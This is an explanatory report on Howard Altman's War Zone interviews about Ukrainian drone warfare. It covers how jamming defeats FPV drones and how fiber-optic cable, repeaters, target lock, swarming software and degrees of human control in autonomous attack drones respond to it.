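# Howard Altman's reporting on jamming and drone autonomy in Ukraine

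## Who is Howard Altman, and why does jamming lead to drones that steer themselves?

Howard Altman is a senior staff writer at The War Zone (TWZ), a news site about defense and military technology. He lives near Tampa, Florida, the home of U.S. Central Command and U.S. Special Operations Command. Military Reporters and Editors' *Howard Altman Joins MRE Board* (2018) describes his beat at the Tampa Bay Times as the military, national security and veterans. A contributor's note in Coffee or Die Magazine also lists the Tampa Tribune and a post as senior managing editor at Military Times. His Ukraine reporting usually takes the form of long interviews, which TWZ publishes as lightly edited questions and answers. *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025), for example, is the first part of a nearly two-hour conversation with a drone commander who uses the call sign Yas. Most of the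 claims about weapons in these interviews come from the person interviewed, while Altman supplies the questions and a short introduction. His drone interviews cover weapons and the people who build and fly them, and do not set out a theory of AI risk.

Much of what Altman's Ukrainian sources describe involves FPV ("first-person view") drones and the jamming used to stop them. An FPV drone is a small aircraft that a pilot flies using live video from its camera. It often carries explosives and is used for a single flight. Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. It is one part of electronic warfare (EW), the use of radio energy to disrupt, deceive or locate an opponent's equipment.

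### How an FPV drone loses its pilot

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. His article *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes a four-propeller drone, 7 to 12 inches along each side, that carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive into its target. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's forward camera, and a navigator gives directions by voice.

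This arrangement depends on two radio links. The control link carries the pilot's commands to a receiver on the drone, and the video link carries the camera picture back to the goggles. If the video link fails, the pilot can still steer but can't see where the drone is going. If the control link fails, the pilot can only watch. The drones that Jajcay's team flew had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation as a backup, because the makers had left these out to save money.

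Jamming depends on how strong the signal and the noise are when they reach the receiver. In open air, radio power falls with the square of distance. Suppose a drone is 10 kilometers from its pilot and diving at a tank 100 meters ahead that has a jammer on its roof. The pilot's signal has travelled a hundred times as far as the noise, so if both transmit at the same power, the signal arrives ten thousand times weaker. A small jammer on a vehicle can therefore overpower a much stronger transmitter, but only once the drone is close. The drone's video travels back to the pilot, so noise has to reach the pilot's receiver to spoil the picture. The tank's jammer has no distance advantage there, although a stronger jammer, or one nearer the pilot, can still disrupt the video.

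Both links need a fairly clear line between drone and pilot. As the drone descends, trees, buildings and rises in the terrain can block that line and cut both links at once. Jajcay's team found some targets impossible to attack because a hill or tall building stood in the way. In footage from these drones, the picture often turns patchy or goes black just before impact.

Jajcay recorded his team's flights and found that enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of them. Another 3 percent failed because of interference from other drones, and about 3 percent because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning. These figures come from one team in one sector. Jajcay also says the 31 percent could have been lower if commanders had not sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on. Still, he ranks the unreliable radio link as by far the greatest obstacle to using the drones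 well.

Pilots' own rough workaround was to climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia would carry it there after the signal was lost. This was much less precise against a doorway or a basement entrance. Fiber-optic drones, which trail a thin glass cable, and repeaters, which relay the radio signal from a better position, keep the pilot connected. Terminal guidance, which steers the drone automatically during the last part of a flight, doesn't need that connection. Jamming breaks the link between the camera and the pilot, but the camera still works, and a computer on the drone can use its picture without radio.

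### Four levels of automation

Soldiers, companies and journalists use "AI drone" and "autonomous" for very different machines. The clearest way to distinguish them is by which decisions a person still makes.

The simplest level is holding the last heading. When the link fails, an autopilot keeps the drone on the course it was already flying, which is a tidier version of what Jajcay's pilots did by hand. By then, the person has already found the target, chosen it and aimed. The autopilot doesn't correct the course if the aim was slightly off or the target moves. The method can work against a parked vehicle, but a car at 30 kilometers an hour covers about 25 meters in three seconds, which is enough for a small warhead to miss it altogether.

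With target lock, the pilot marks an object in the camera image, and software follows it from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it. This requires machine vision, which is software that extracts information from camera images, but the software doesn't have to identify the object. In the second part of his interview with Altman, TWZ's *Ukrainian Commander’s Exclusive Insights On Brutal Drone Warfare On The Frontline*, Yas gives the example of SETH, his battalion's winged attack drone. Once the crew indicates a target, SETH's guidance system relies on contrast in the picture.

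Because the drone steers toward the object's current position, it can in principle hit a moving vehicle once it has locked on. The pilot still picks the target and the moment to commit, but can call off the attack only while the link to the drone holds.

A drone can lose its lock on a target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, locked onto an armored vehicle but swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The same paper cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that drones with machine vision had trouble homing in on moving targets, and that FPV cameras could not recognize a target at 500 meters.

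A reporter for the news site WhoWhatWhy watched The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that develops autonomy for drones, test attacks from different angles on a road near Kyiv. An old Soviet Lada with protective metal nets drove up and down as the target. One employee called for an attempt from 200 meters with a steep dive. When the pilot locked onto the car, a green marker in the center of the screen turned red, and the drone took over the steering, adjusted its path and dove. Just before impact, the pilot took back control and broke off the attack to save the Lada for the next run.

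A person chose the car and a person called off the strike, so the radio link must have been working to the end. The run therefore demonstrated the steering but not how the system copes with jamming. The article gives no count of hits and misses. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the company's chief executive, told WhoWhatWhy that only about 10 percent of attack drones under human control hit their targets. Jajcay recorded 43 percent, or 20 to 30 percent when he included the missions his team had to turn down. Azhnyuk may give a lower figure because he has a product to sell, but the two men may also be counting different flights.

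NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a similar exercise by the same company, again with a worn-out car but on a dirt road. The pilot let go of the stick after the drone locked on. According to the article, the onboard computer takes control for the last 500 meters.

A further step is recognizing kinds of object, which developers make possible by training software on large numbers of images until it can sort what the camera picks up into classes such as person, truck or tank. Euromaidan Press' *They evolve* describes an early version that Wild Hornets, a Ukrainian group of volunteer engineers, showed in April 2024. The software highlighted people in green, the operator selected one with a button on the remote control, and that silhouette turned red as tracking began. WhoWhatWhy credits The Fourth Law's system with telling a truck, a decoy and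 a tank apart, which a test on a single car could not show.

With recognition software, a person still decides which of the highlighted objects to attack and needs a working video link to do it, so recognition alone doesn't solve the problem of jamming. The software also makes mistakes. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces says that in battlefield tests, drones with AI assistance regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. Detection gets worse quickly when an object fills only a few pixels. Snow can confuse software trained on images without it, and so can a coat of paint. After Ukraine's Spiderweb drone attack on Russian air bases, Russian crews changed the look of their aircraft with paint and tires. The software can also produce false positives, labeling something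 as a target when it isn't one, though a pilot looking at the screen has a chance to catch them.

Letting a drone choose its own target removes that check. People still decide where to send the drone, which kinds of object it may attack and how certain a match must be. TWZ's editor-in-chief, Tyler Rogoway, discussed that last setting in an early 2024 essay, *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*. One side in a desperate war might set the threshold low to get as many attacks as possible, while another, under pressure to protect civilians, might set it high. Rogoway expected terrible errors to remain possible even at the strictest setting still useful in combat, and added that human operators make them too. If the drone also has no link to an operator, no one can approve the attack (a human "in the loop") or watch and stop it (a human "on the loop").

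Jamming pushes developers in this direction because target lock only covers the end of the flight. The pilot still needs a working link to bring the drone close enough to mark a target. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, cited by the Institute for the Study of War, complained that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, so crews struggled to stay connected from launch onward. A drone that navigates alone and selects its own target needs no link at any stage, and it gives off no radio signal that the enemy could detect.

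At least one Ukrainian manufacturer says that fully autonomous drones have already killed people. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about the middle of 2024. The crews had no connection to the drones and no video from them. Tom's Hardware quotes the industry source as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The account surfaced two years after the event and concerns a one-off test. If the account is accurate, the drones would not have spared friendly troops or civilians, so the people who launched them had to be sure that only enemies were in the area.

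### TWZ's 2024 article on automated attack

It can be hard to tell from the outside which of these levels a drone has. Two of Altman's colleagues, Rogoway and the staff writer Thomas Newdick, ran into this difficulty in 2024, when Ukrainian videos of "automated" strikes began to circulate, and described it in TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine’s FPV Drones*.

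The first video showed an FPV drone hitting a Russian tank at the edge of a tree line, reportedly in a joint operation by Ukraine's 60th and 63rd Mechanized Brigades. Serhii Sternenko, an activist and video blogger who raises money for drones, announced on X that Ukrainian drones could now hit targets "almost independently." He said the drone flew into active jamming and completed the strike on its own. He asked for donations to buy more than 1,300 of the drones and to develop the technology. A second video showed a strike on a car parked beside a road.

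Newdick and Rogoway found the claims "a bit overblown." The footage of the tank strike was shot from too far away to show any detail of the drone, and both targets were standing still. An autopilot that held the last heading could have produced the same footage as a real target lock. A hit on a moving target would have been better evidence of a lock. Newdick and Rogoway accepted that some automation was probably at work and thought even the simple kind would be useful, since it would help against jammers on vehicles and signal loss near the ground. For comparison, they pointed to the American Switchblade, a small attack munition Ukraine already had, whose autopilot flies the final run after a person has designated the target.

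Russia was working on the same thing. According to Euromaidan Press, the Ukrainian analyst Serhii Flesh said in January 2024 that he had intercepted video from a Russian FPV drone with machine vision. In April, a Ukrainian commander with the call sign Magyar published an analysis of a captured Russian drone with automatic targeting. He thought FPV drones failed mainly because pilots lost control of them through jamming and the radio horizon, and that the new module dealt with this for a modest extra cost. The module would also let a beginner do the work of an experienced pilot, who otherwise has to fly the hardest part of the attack by hand.

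Newdick and Rogoway expected that drones able to select and attack their own targets would follow, "very possibly in the near future." If the manufacturer's account of Chasiv Yar is right, the first such drones flew within months.

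## What did jamming do to one Azov drone battalion, and how did it respond?

About a year after the reported test near Chasiv Yar, a drone battalion in the same region was responding to Russian jamming mainly with new frequencies, radio relays and fiber-optic cable. This was the Unmanned Systems Battalion of the 12th Special Forces Brigade Azov, part of Ukraine's National Guard. Altman interviewed its commander, Yas, on May 26, 2025, when the unit was fighting in and around the ruined city of Toretsk.

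The brigade had set up the battalion the previous October. By the time of the interview, the battalion had several hundred troops and tens of thousands of drones, and it operated to a depth of about 25 kilometers. Yas told TWZ that unmanned systems engaged about 80 percent of his brigade's targets, but said the true share was probably a bit lower. Other weapons were scarce, and a single artillery shell cost $3,000, so the brigade often had little else to send when jamming stopped a drone.

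### The contest over frequencies

Yas describes a cycle in which Russian specialists learn to jam the channel that carries the battalion's commands to its drones, and the Russian army quickly distributes the countermeasure to its troops. The battalion then moves to another channel, and the cycle repeats. The same happened with the video link.

Changing frequency helps because a jammer only works on the frequencies it covers. A jammer that spreads the same power over twice as many frequencies puts half as much into each, so covering everything takes either stronger equipment or more of it. Yas thought the Russian advantage was the quantity of equipment, not its quality, though he also ranked Russian electronic warfare among the best in the world. According to Yas, a new frequency helps the battalion only until the Russian army has spread a countermeasure through its forces. He did not say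 how long that usually takes.

Another National Guard unit, Typhoon, responded to jamming by keeping records of it. One of its analysts, "Alex," spoke to Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, about six months after Altman's interview. When Alex learns which frequencies a Russian jammer covers, he tells pilots which control and video channels they can still use. If a pilot loses control ten minutes into a flight, the unit looks at the frequency, altitude and route, and collects such cases over time to find patterns. His account supports the cycle that Yas described.

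### Other reasons drones fail

Friendly drones crowd the same frequencies. When Altman asked how well radio-controlled drones did, the first problem Yas named was this "frequency overloading." The battalion agreed with neighboring units on who would use which frequency, and experimented with transmitters and receivers. Yas expected the crowding to get worse, since both armies would fly more drones. Ukrainian jammers add to the interference. Teams from different units often work in one sector without telling each other when they will switch their jammers on, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025).

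Drones also lose the signal behind hills and buildings, which Yas calls radio shadow, and Russian soldiers shoot some of them down. The state-supplied radio drones usually could not operate more than five to eight kilometers from the contact line. Many arrived from the factory in poor condition, so the battalion's workshop reworked every new drone and the pilots tested it again at their position.

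A better link or terminal guidance can help with jamming, crowding and shadow, but neither helps much if the drone has a bad motor or a soldier shoots it with a rifle.

### What the percentages mean

When Altman asked what share of fiber-optic drones hit their targets, Yas put the chance at about 50 percent for a "totally functional" drone, which excludes any that fail before the mission. Later, he distinguished reaching a target from striking it, and put a fiber-optic drone's chance of reaching its target at "50% and higher." The two answers agree only if nearly every drone that reaches its target also hits it, but Yas said strikes are much less likely to succeed when soldiers are moving or sheltering in basements and dugouts.

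The second version is more useful for comparison because Yas also gave a figure for radio drones, whose chance of reaching the target "can decrease to 30%." That figure describes bad conditions, not an average. A moment later he said that reaching a target is "not a problem" for a radio-controlled drone, which is hard to reconcile with 30 percent. These are all a commander's spoken estimates, whereas Jajcay's 43 percent came from a log.

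The following calculation is this report's own, not Yas's or Altman's, and assumes that 30 percent of radio drones and 50 percent of fiber-optic drones arrive. At those rates, a crew launches an average of 3.3 radio drones (1 ÷ 0.3) or two fiber-optic drones for each one that arrives. Yas put the price of a fiber-optic model with a 10-kilometer range at about $1,200, so each arrival costs about $2,400. A radio drone would have to cost less than about $720 to be cheaper per arrival, though that limit would be higher in better conditions.

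Yas also said his crews prefer to send two or three drones at a target instead of one. If each radio drone has a 30 percent chance of arriving and the failures are independent, sending three gives a 66 percent chance that at least one arrives (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Sending two gives a 51 percent chance, about the same as for a single fiber-optic drone.

But a jammer near the target affects every drone that uses the frequencies it covers, so the failures are not independent. Suppose a jammer stops every drone on 40 percent of missions, and each drone has an even chance of arriving on the rest. Each drone still arrives 30 percent of the time overall, but three together have only about a 53 percent chance of at least one arrival, and adding more drones cannot raise that chance above 60 percent. Putting the drones on different frequencies would help, as long as the jammer does not cover them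 all.

### What cable solves and what it costs

A fiber-optic drone trails a glass thread about as wide as a human hair, which unwinds from a spool under the aircraft. The drone has no radio receiver for a jammer to overwhelm. Yas also valued the lack of radio signals for Russian sensors to detect. Hills and buildings matter less too. An FPV team commander in Ukraine's Achilles regiment told The Kyiv Independent that the drones were very good for flying into sheds and hangars to look for a target and strike it at once.

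The spool of fiber adds weight, so the drone needs a larger frame, stronger motors and a bigger battery. This makes it slower, less agile and easier to shoot down. The fiber also shines in sunlight, and the Achilles commander moved his launch positions more often because the enemy could follow the fiber back to them. Yas called the technology fragile. Mishandling could tear the fiber or set off the explosive, and an unskilled pilot could lose a lot of drones.

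Some of the early trouble with fiber-optic drones came from Ukrainian manufacturers, many of which bought the systems in China and resold them without understanding them. Azov's technicians had to switch off the radio signal on these drones themselves. Some manufacturers listened to the battalion's complaints and improved.

Despite these advantages, fewer than 5 percent of the battalion's drones used fiber in May 2025. Yas blamed demand, saying that good manufacturers had waiting lists of two to three months and that he would not buy poor drones to avoid the wait. He also said that the Ukrainian state had organized the supply of simple radio drones but not fiber-optic ones, while Russia ran such programs at the state level. His crews had used fiber-optic drones effectively at up to 15 kilometers, and he knew of successful Ukrainian flights at 20 kilometers. Russian crews were already flying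 them up to 30 kilometers.

Azov was still ahead of most of the Ukrainian army. In March 2025 Kyrylo Veres, commander of the K-2 drone regiment, estimated that about one Ukrainian drone unit in ten was using fiber effectively.

Both armies had been looking to AI for an answer to jamming, but in 2024 Russia had introduced drones controlled by cable as an alternative. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian engineers chose cable because automatic targeting was often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware on each drone.

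### What repeaters solve and what they cost

With so little fiber available, the battalion relied on improving its radio links. Yas called it a misconception that repeaters only increase range. His unit first used them to reach places in radio shadow, and later to cover longer distances, once it had stronger carrier drones and better parts.

Yas preferred to put the repeater directly above the target. To attack inside a building, the crew landed one drone on the roof as a relay and then flew a second one in. Yas told Altman that the picture was "just perfect."

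A closer transmitter also helps against jamming. If the pilot is 10 kilometers from the drone and a repeater is 1 kilometer from it, the repeater's signal arrives a hundred times stronger at the same power. A jammer of equal power then has to be within about a kilometer of the drone to drown out the signal. Repeaters don't remove the problem entirely, because a jammer on a tank's roof can still drown out the signal during the drone's final dive.

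Yas said repeaters were "not a magic pill." Each one needs an aircraft, a battery and someone to look after them. The battalion steered its ground robots through repeaters mounted on Mavics, small commercial quadcopters. The Mavic had to keep flying back to recharge, and a single operation could last from two hours to a whole night. Yas had also looked into "mothership" drones, which carry FPV drones toward the front and relay their signals. The highest offer he heard was about $200,000, the price of more than 160 of his fiber-optic drones, so the battalion began experimenting with its own.

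Ukraine has since used relays for much longer-range attacks. In November 2026, Haslam (2026) reported in *Ukraine deploys homemade 'flying modems' in daring drone attack* that a chain of airborne relays carried live video from an attack on the Crimean Bridge while Russia tried to jam the signal.

Yas's battalion had some automation in SETH, its attack drone with target lock. But SETH was expensive, he considered the technology raw, and the reconnaissance drone paired with it also served as a repeater. For everyday FPV flights, he responded to jamming with other frequencies, better relays and as much good fiber as he could buy, all of which kept a pilot in control.

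### Fiber-optic drones in 2026

By September 2026, fiber drones made up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. That figure is for the whole Guard, not Yas's battalion, but it is far above his 5 percent. Ukrainian units have also found new uses for fiber drones, including ambushes, according to 24 Канал's *Україна знайшла нове застосування для дронів на оптоволокні* (2026).

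One Ukrainian soldier, however, saw fewer fiber-optic drones. Dimko Zhluktenko wrote in May 2026 that fiber was still in use "although not as much as it used to be." 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote that a 50-kilometer spool that once cost $300 now cost $2,500. He was describing what he saw months before the Guard's figure came out, and supply differs a great deal between units.

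Several reports confirm the rise in price. Bare fiber went from $4 or $5 per kilometer to $20 and sometimes $30, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* (2026), and manufacturers had to fill existing contracts at a loss. Ukrainian drone strikes in the spring of 2025 had shut Russia's only optical fiber plant, so both armies now depend on China for fiber, where they compete with each other and with companies building AI data centers.

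Russia buys optical fiber centrally, in bulk and directly from Chinese suppliers, while Ukrainian orders come from hundreds of companies and middlemen, a Ukrainian trader told the Financial Times (summarized in Pressorg24's *россия активно закупает китайское оптоволокно на фоне дефицита материала для дронов*). Yas had made much the same complaint about the state's role 18 months earlier.

The higher price adds most to the cost of long-range drones. Going from $4 to $30 per kilometer adds about $260 to a 10-kilometer drone like the one Yas priced at $1,200, but $780 to one that flies 30 kilometers. Spools are still getting longer. Safronov (2026) reported in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* that a Chinese company was offering reels of up to 100 kilometers on the Russian market by November 2026, although this is not evidence that a drone has flown that far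 with a warhead.

Some manufacturers are turning to satellite links instead. Oleksiy Babenko, a drone company director, told Militarnyi that the fiber for a drone with a 35-kilometer range costs about $700, or 30,000 hryvnias, while a Starlink terminal costs 18,000 hryvnias. With Starlink, he said, a pilot could fly the drone from a café in Kyiv. Like fiber, Starlink would keep a person at the controls, but the link would depend on one American company.

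Scarce fiber may also increase demand for autonomy. Roy Gardiner, an analyst at Defense Tech for Ukraine, told 404 Media that work on drones with at least partial autonomy would speed up as fiber-optic drones became harder to get. By 2026 the Azov corps was using AI-enhanced drones against Russian supply lines. One of its officers described their use in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*.

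## What did Altman's sources say their drones could do without a pilot?

Yas's battalion had one type of drone that could steer itself into a target, the winged SETH. Khomenko reported in *Azov Fighters Deploy ‘Shahed-Like’ UAS SETH Strike Drones on the Front Lines* that the Come Back Alive foundation bought the drones for the Azov brigade. The foundation's press service called the system "fully automated," a stronger claim than Yas made. In footage from the brigade, a crew used a reconnaissance drone to point out a Russian military truck, and SETH then attacked it.

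### What SETH does after the pilot marks a target

Yas told Altman that SETH's pilot gives all the commands, including when to center on the target and fly toward it. The drone, he said, "doesn't have any auto-detection or auto-guidance systems." In the same answer, he described a "contrast target acquisition system." He said the crew sees the picture and indicates what to capture, and "after that, the guidance system comes into action."

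Taken literally, Yas's denial that SETH guides itself contradicts his own explanation of how it works. He probably meant that SETH can't find a target or decide to attack one. Once the crew has marked a target, software does the steering, which most engineers would call automatic guidance. The foundation's description, "fully automated", fits only the last part of the flight.

A contrast lock tracks a target by brightness and does very little to interpret the picture. A camera image is a grid of brightness values. When the pilot marks a truck, the software looks for a patch clearly lighter or darker than its surroundings and calculates the patch's center. It then finds the patch in the same area of the next frame and turns the drone to bring it back to the middle of the image. If the camera sees 90 degrees across 640 pixels, a patch 40 pixels right of center means the drone is pointing about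 7 degrees too far left.

This method can easily track a dark truck on snow but has trouble when the same truck is under trees. If the truck drives into shadow or passes something equally dark, the software can follow the wrong patch because it can't recognize a truck. "Michael," who commands the Typhoon drone unit, ran into this problem when his unit tried out AI target lock. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) quotes him as calling the results inconclusive, since the target had to be "highly distinguishable from the background."

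Altman didn't ask Yas about the contradiction. He asked next about the drone's range, which Yas put at up to 40 kilometers, and its three-kilogram warhead. The interview doesn't establish whether SETH finishes its attack if the link fails after the lock, or whether the pilot can still abort it.

Yas also declined to say how successful SETH had been in combat. He said that, on paper, SETH and its reconnaissance drone could engage high-value targets with a probability of up to 100 percent. Each system cost several hundred thousand dollars, so he wanted to save it for targets such as air defenses. Yas had no drone to sell, and his unit had received this one through a charity, which might have made him polite about it. That makes his description of the technology as "quite raw" more believable.

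### Why Yas would not arm ground robots

Yas was more wary of ground robots. His battalion used them to carry supplies, including blood, and had tried using some as bombs, but these usually failed to reach the target. When Altman asked about robots with machine guns, Yas said he was afraid of friendly fire because the machines could behave unexpectedly. He would not rely on systems built from Chinese parts until the state set standards for them. Even then, he did not expect an "ultimate guarantee" that they wouldn't harm his own troops.

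Other Ukrainian units accepted the risk. That same summer, one robot with a 12.7-millimeter machine gun defended an intersection for 45 days, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). Drones overhead spotted Russian movement and alerted its remote operator. The robot's record partly addresses Yas's worry about reliability, but a person was operating the gun. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) likewise describes most ground robots as remotely operated, with some autonomous capabilities.

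### Deborah Fairlamb and the size of a swarm

In July 2025, Altman asked Deborah Fairlamb, an American investor in Kyiv, about Yas's concern without naming him. She talked about rough terrain and rescuing wounded soldiers but did not address friendly fire. Most of what she said about autonomy concerned Swarmer, a company whose software coordinates groups of drones. Her firm, Green Flag Ventures, had invested in Swarmer, as she says in TWZ's *Critical Weapons Development Lessons From Ukraine Are Not Being Learned*.

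Altman asked whether weapons were really flying in swarms. Strictly, a swarm is several drones that coordinate with one another under one operator. Fairlamb said what people called swarms was "for the most part" still "one operator, one drone," with some coordination within the unit. She contrasted this with Chinese light shows, in which a thousand drones follow a program and rely on GPS. Drones on a battlefield have to manage without GPS and with little or no radio contact, so they need some autonomy and a way to communicate with each other.

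Altman asked if that was happening now, and Fairlamb replied, "It is." She wasn't sure she could give specifics about which drones were involved or who was using the software. When Altman later asked how many drones one person could control, she said Swarmer's product was in battlefield operation and allowed one operator to fly "tens of simultaneously airborne drones."

These answers are compatible if Swarmer was a rare exception, or if "tens" described what the product allowed rather than how soldiers used it. Fairlamb had a financial reason to prefer the larger number. She also warned Altman about "a fair amount of false advertising" by companies that claimed to have tested their products in battle in Ukraine, which is a good reason to check her claim too.

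Two months later, the Wall Street Journal interviewed a Ukrainian officer who used the software. His unit had deployed it more than 100 times, usually with three drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). Other units had flown up to eight at once in combat, well short of "tens." Groups of 25 had flown only in tests, and the company was preparing a test with 100.

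A standard mission sent one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs against a Russian trench, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*. Ukrainian forces had first used the software about a year earlier to lay mines. A mission needed three people (a planner, a navigator and an operator) instead of the usual nine. This reduction helps an army short of soldiers, but the mission still needed one person per drone.

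Swarming helps drones resist jamming in much the same way a nearby repeater does, because the drones coordinate over short distances. A jammer right beside the target could still cut off their communication.

In a July 2024 podcast, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 247*, Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, had explained how the operator and the software divide the work. The operator sets goals, targets and priorities instead of flying, and may not know which drone will carry out a task. The software can swap drones or cancel an attack it classifies as unachievable, but a person must confirm each attack. He said beginners learned the system in ten minutes and experienced pilots in three hours, and that some pilots feared their commanders would send them to the trenches once drones flew themselves.

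*Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Swarmer's drones as choosing among themselves which one attacks first and when. This fits Kupriienko's account if a person approves the strike and the drones then decide the order and timing.

Accounts of how common such swarms are differ widely. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls them a "battlefield staple," while RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) finds no use "on any meaningful scale" in Ukraine. This is partly because they define swarms differently. RUSI, a British defense think tank, means groups that react to new situations by themselves, so three drones bombing a known trench might not qualify. Ukraine's Arms Monitor cites a figure of more than 100,000 combat missions with Swarmer's technology since April 2024, but that total does not show how many involved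 several drones, let alone tens.

A lack of demand may also keep swarms small. Yas told Altman that his battalion had never sent 10 or 20 drones at once and thought doing so was inappropriate at its level. Engineers were still developing swarms of interceptors, which hunt other drones, when Kyiv Post published *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds*. They thought the most realistic next step was for one operator to control several interceptors.

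### Interceptors, gun turrets and the human "on the loop"

By 2026 Altman was asking his sources directly how much control people kept over the drones. If the person does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not attack, while one with a human on the loop does.

In May 2026 Altman interviewed Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology incubator. TWZ published the first half of the interview as *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*, which covers the small drones that intercept Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones. Hrytseniuk said that interceptors sometimes had a human in the loop but mostly had one on the loop, because waiting for a decision made them less effective. Some fly at nearly 200 miles per hour, or about 90 meters a second, so they would travel about 270 meters during a three-second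 wait for approval. The risk to people is lower than in a ground attack because a Shahed has no one aboard, though a mistake could still hit a friendly aircraft.

A newer interceptor system automates 95 percent of the work from launch to impact, according to *Next-generation interceptors* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. An operator selects a target and orders the attack, and the interceptor then flies there, identifies the enemy drone and tracks it. This counts as having a person in the loop because the operator approved the attack, but the approval comes before the interceptor has identified anything for itself.

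Hrytseniuk was less clear about guns on ground robots, which Altman (2026) covered in *Inside The Effort To Build Ukraine’s Ground Robot Arsenal*. Ukraine had more than ten models of combat robot by then, some used to shoot down drones, and Hrytseniuk said all their turrets contained elements of AI. He listed object recognition, classification, tracking and "providing recommendations for the operator on what to do." Altman then asked whether the systems acquired the target, worked out its distance, altitude and speed, and opened fire on their own. Hrytseniuk said "Yes" but declined to give technical details because Ukraine was ahead of Russia in this field.

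Unlike a turret that opens fire on its own, one that only makes recommendations needs a person to act. Altman had asked about several functions at once, so the "yes" may have referred more to the measurements than to the shooting. Some turrets may also have both modes. Altman then asked about fiber-optic cable, and the point stayed unresolved. Hrytseniuk's job is to promote the more than 2,300 companies in Brave1, and he told Altman that they could raise interceptor production well above 2,000 a day for export contracts. He therefore has reason both to present the weapons as advanced and to reassure foreign buyers about human control.

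### A year later at Azov

In June 2026 Altman published an interview with an anonymous officer of the First Corps Azov, which includes Yas's brigade. The officer described drones with abilities that Yas had said SETH lacked. His unit added Starlink and made other modifications to small winged drones, including the American-made Hornet, so that they could reach Russian supply roads up to 250 kilometers away. Testing began early in the winter, and combat use followed in January or February.

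The officer told The War Zone that in autonomous flight, the AI can recognize the type of target and attack it without an operator. This lets a crew launch several drones at once, with one watching a target while another hits it. Units divide a road into sections and send drones out in what he called "hunting mode." Intelligence staff tell the units which vehicles and cargoes matter most.

Altman asked the officer whether a person was in the loop, on the loop or absent. The officer said a person usually made the final decision because the unit didn't want to rely too much on AI. He agreed when Altman asked if this was "man in the loop", but added that "technically men can be out of this loop." Human approval was thus the corps's policy rather than a technical limit, and a commander could change it without new hardware.

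The officer also disputed that AI is mainly a response to jamming. He said electronic warfare made up about 10 percent of Russian efforts against drones, which also included nets, interceptors and hundreds of men with shotguns. He added that AI also helped with navigation and identifying targets. Jajcay's 31 percent is the share of flights lost near the front, so the two figures are not comparable. The officer's figure suggests that deep behind the lines, the wish to fly more drones with fewer people matters as much as jamming.

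He withheld the details of the modifications and did not identify the other communication systems or types of drone. He had nothing to sell either, but he credited his own corps with inventing the campaign. He also said that Russia had no effective answer to it yet, which a serving officer would want Russians to read.

Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, reported that Russia had already painted some trucks in disruptive patterns that seemed meant to confuse machine vision. De Cubber, a robotics expert, told RFE/RL that such patterns would affect a detector if its database did not include them. An operator watching the video would still see a truck, which is a practical argument for the corps's policy in addition to the ethical one.

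### Fire Point's long-range drones

Iryna Terekh runs Fire Point, which makes the long-range FP-1 and FP-2 attack drones and the Flamingo cruise missile. Altman interviewed her in the summer of 2026 for TWZ's *Ukraine’s Fire Point CEO On How It’s Making Missiles And Drones*. She said that the company used AI for "visual map-matching for final target corrections," and that a person still made the final decision.

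Without satellite navigation, a drone estimates its position from its own measured movements, and small errors add up. A heading error of one degree puts it about 1.7 kilometers off course after 100 kilometers. With map-matching, the drone's computer compares the camera view with stored images of the ground, finds the best fit and corrects its estimate of the drone's position. This suits fixed targets such as refineries and bridges.

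Ships are harder targets, since they move and open water has no landmarks. Terekh said that pilots controlled the FP-2 by hand, with some AI assistance, when they attacked Russian shipping in the Sea of Azov. A pilot could aim for the most vulnerable part of a ship. The drone also had other ways to connect if one link failed. When Altman asked what they were, Terekh refused to say, because the more she explained, the faster Russia would find countermeasures.

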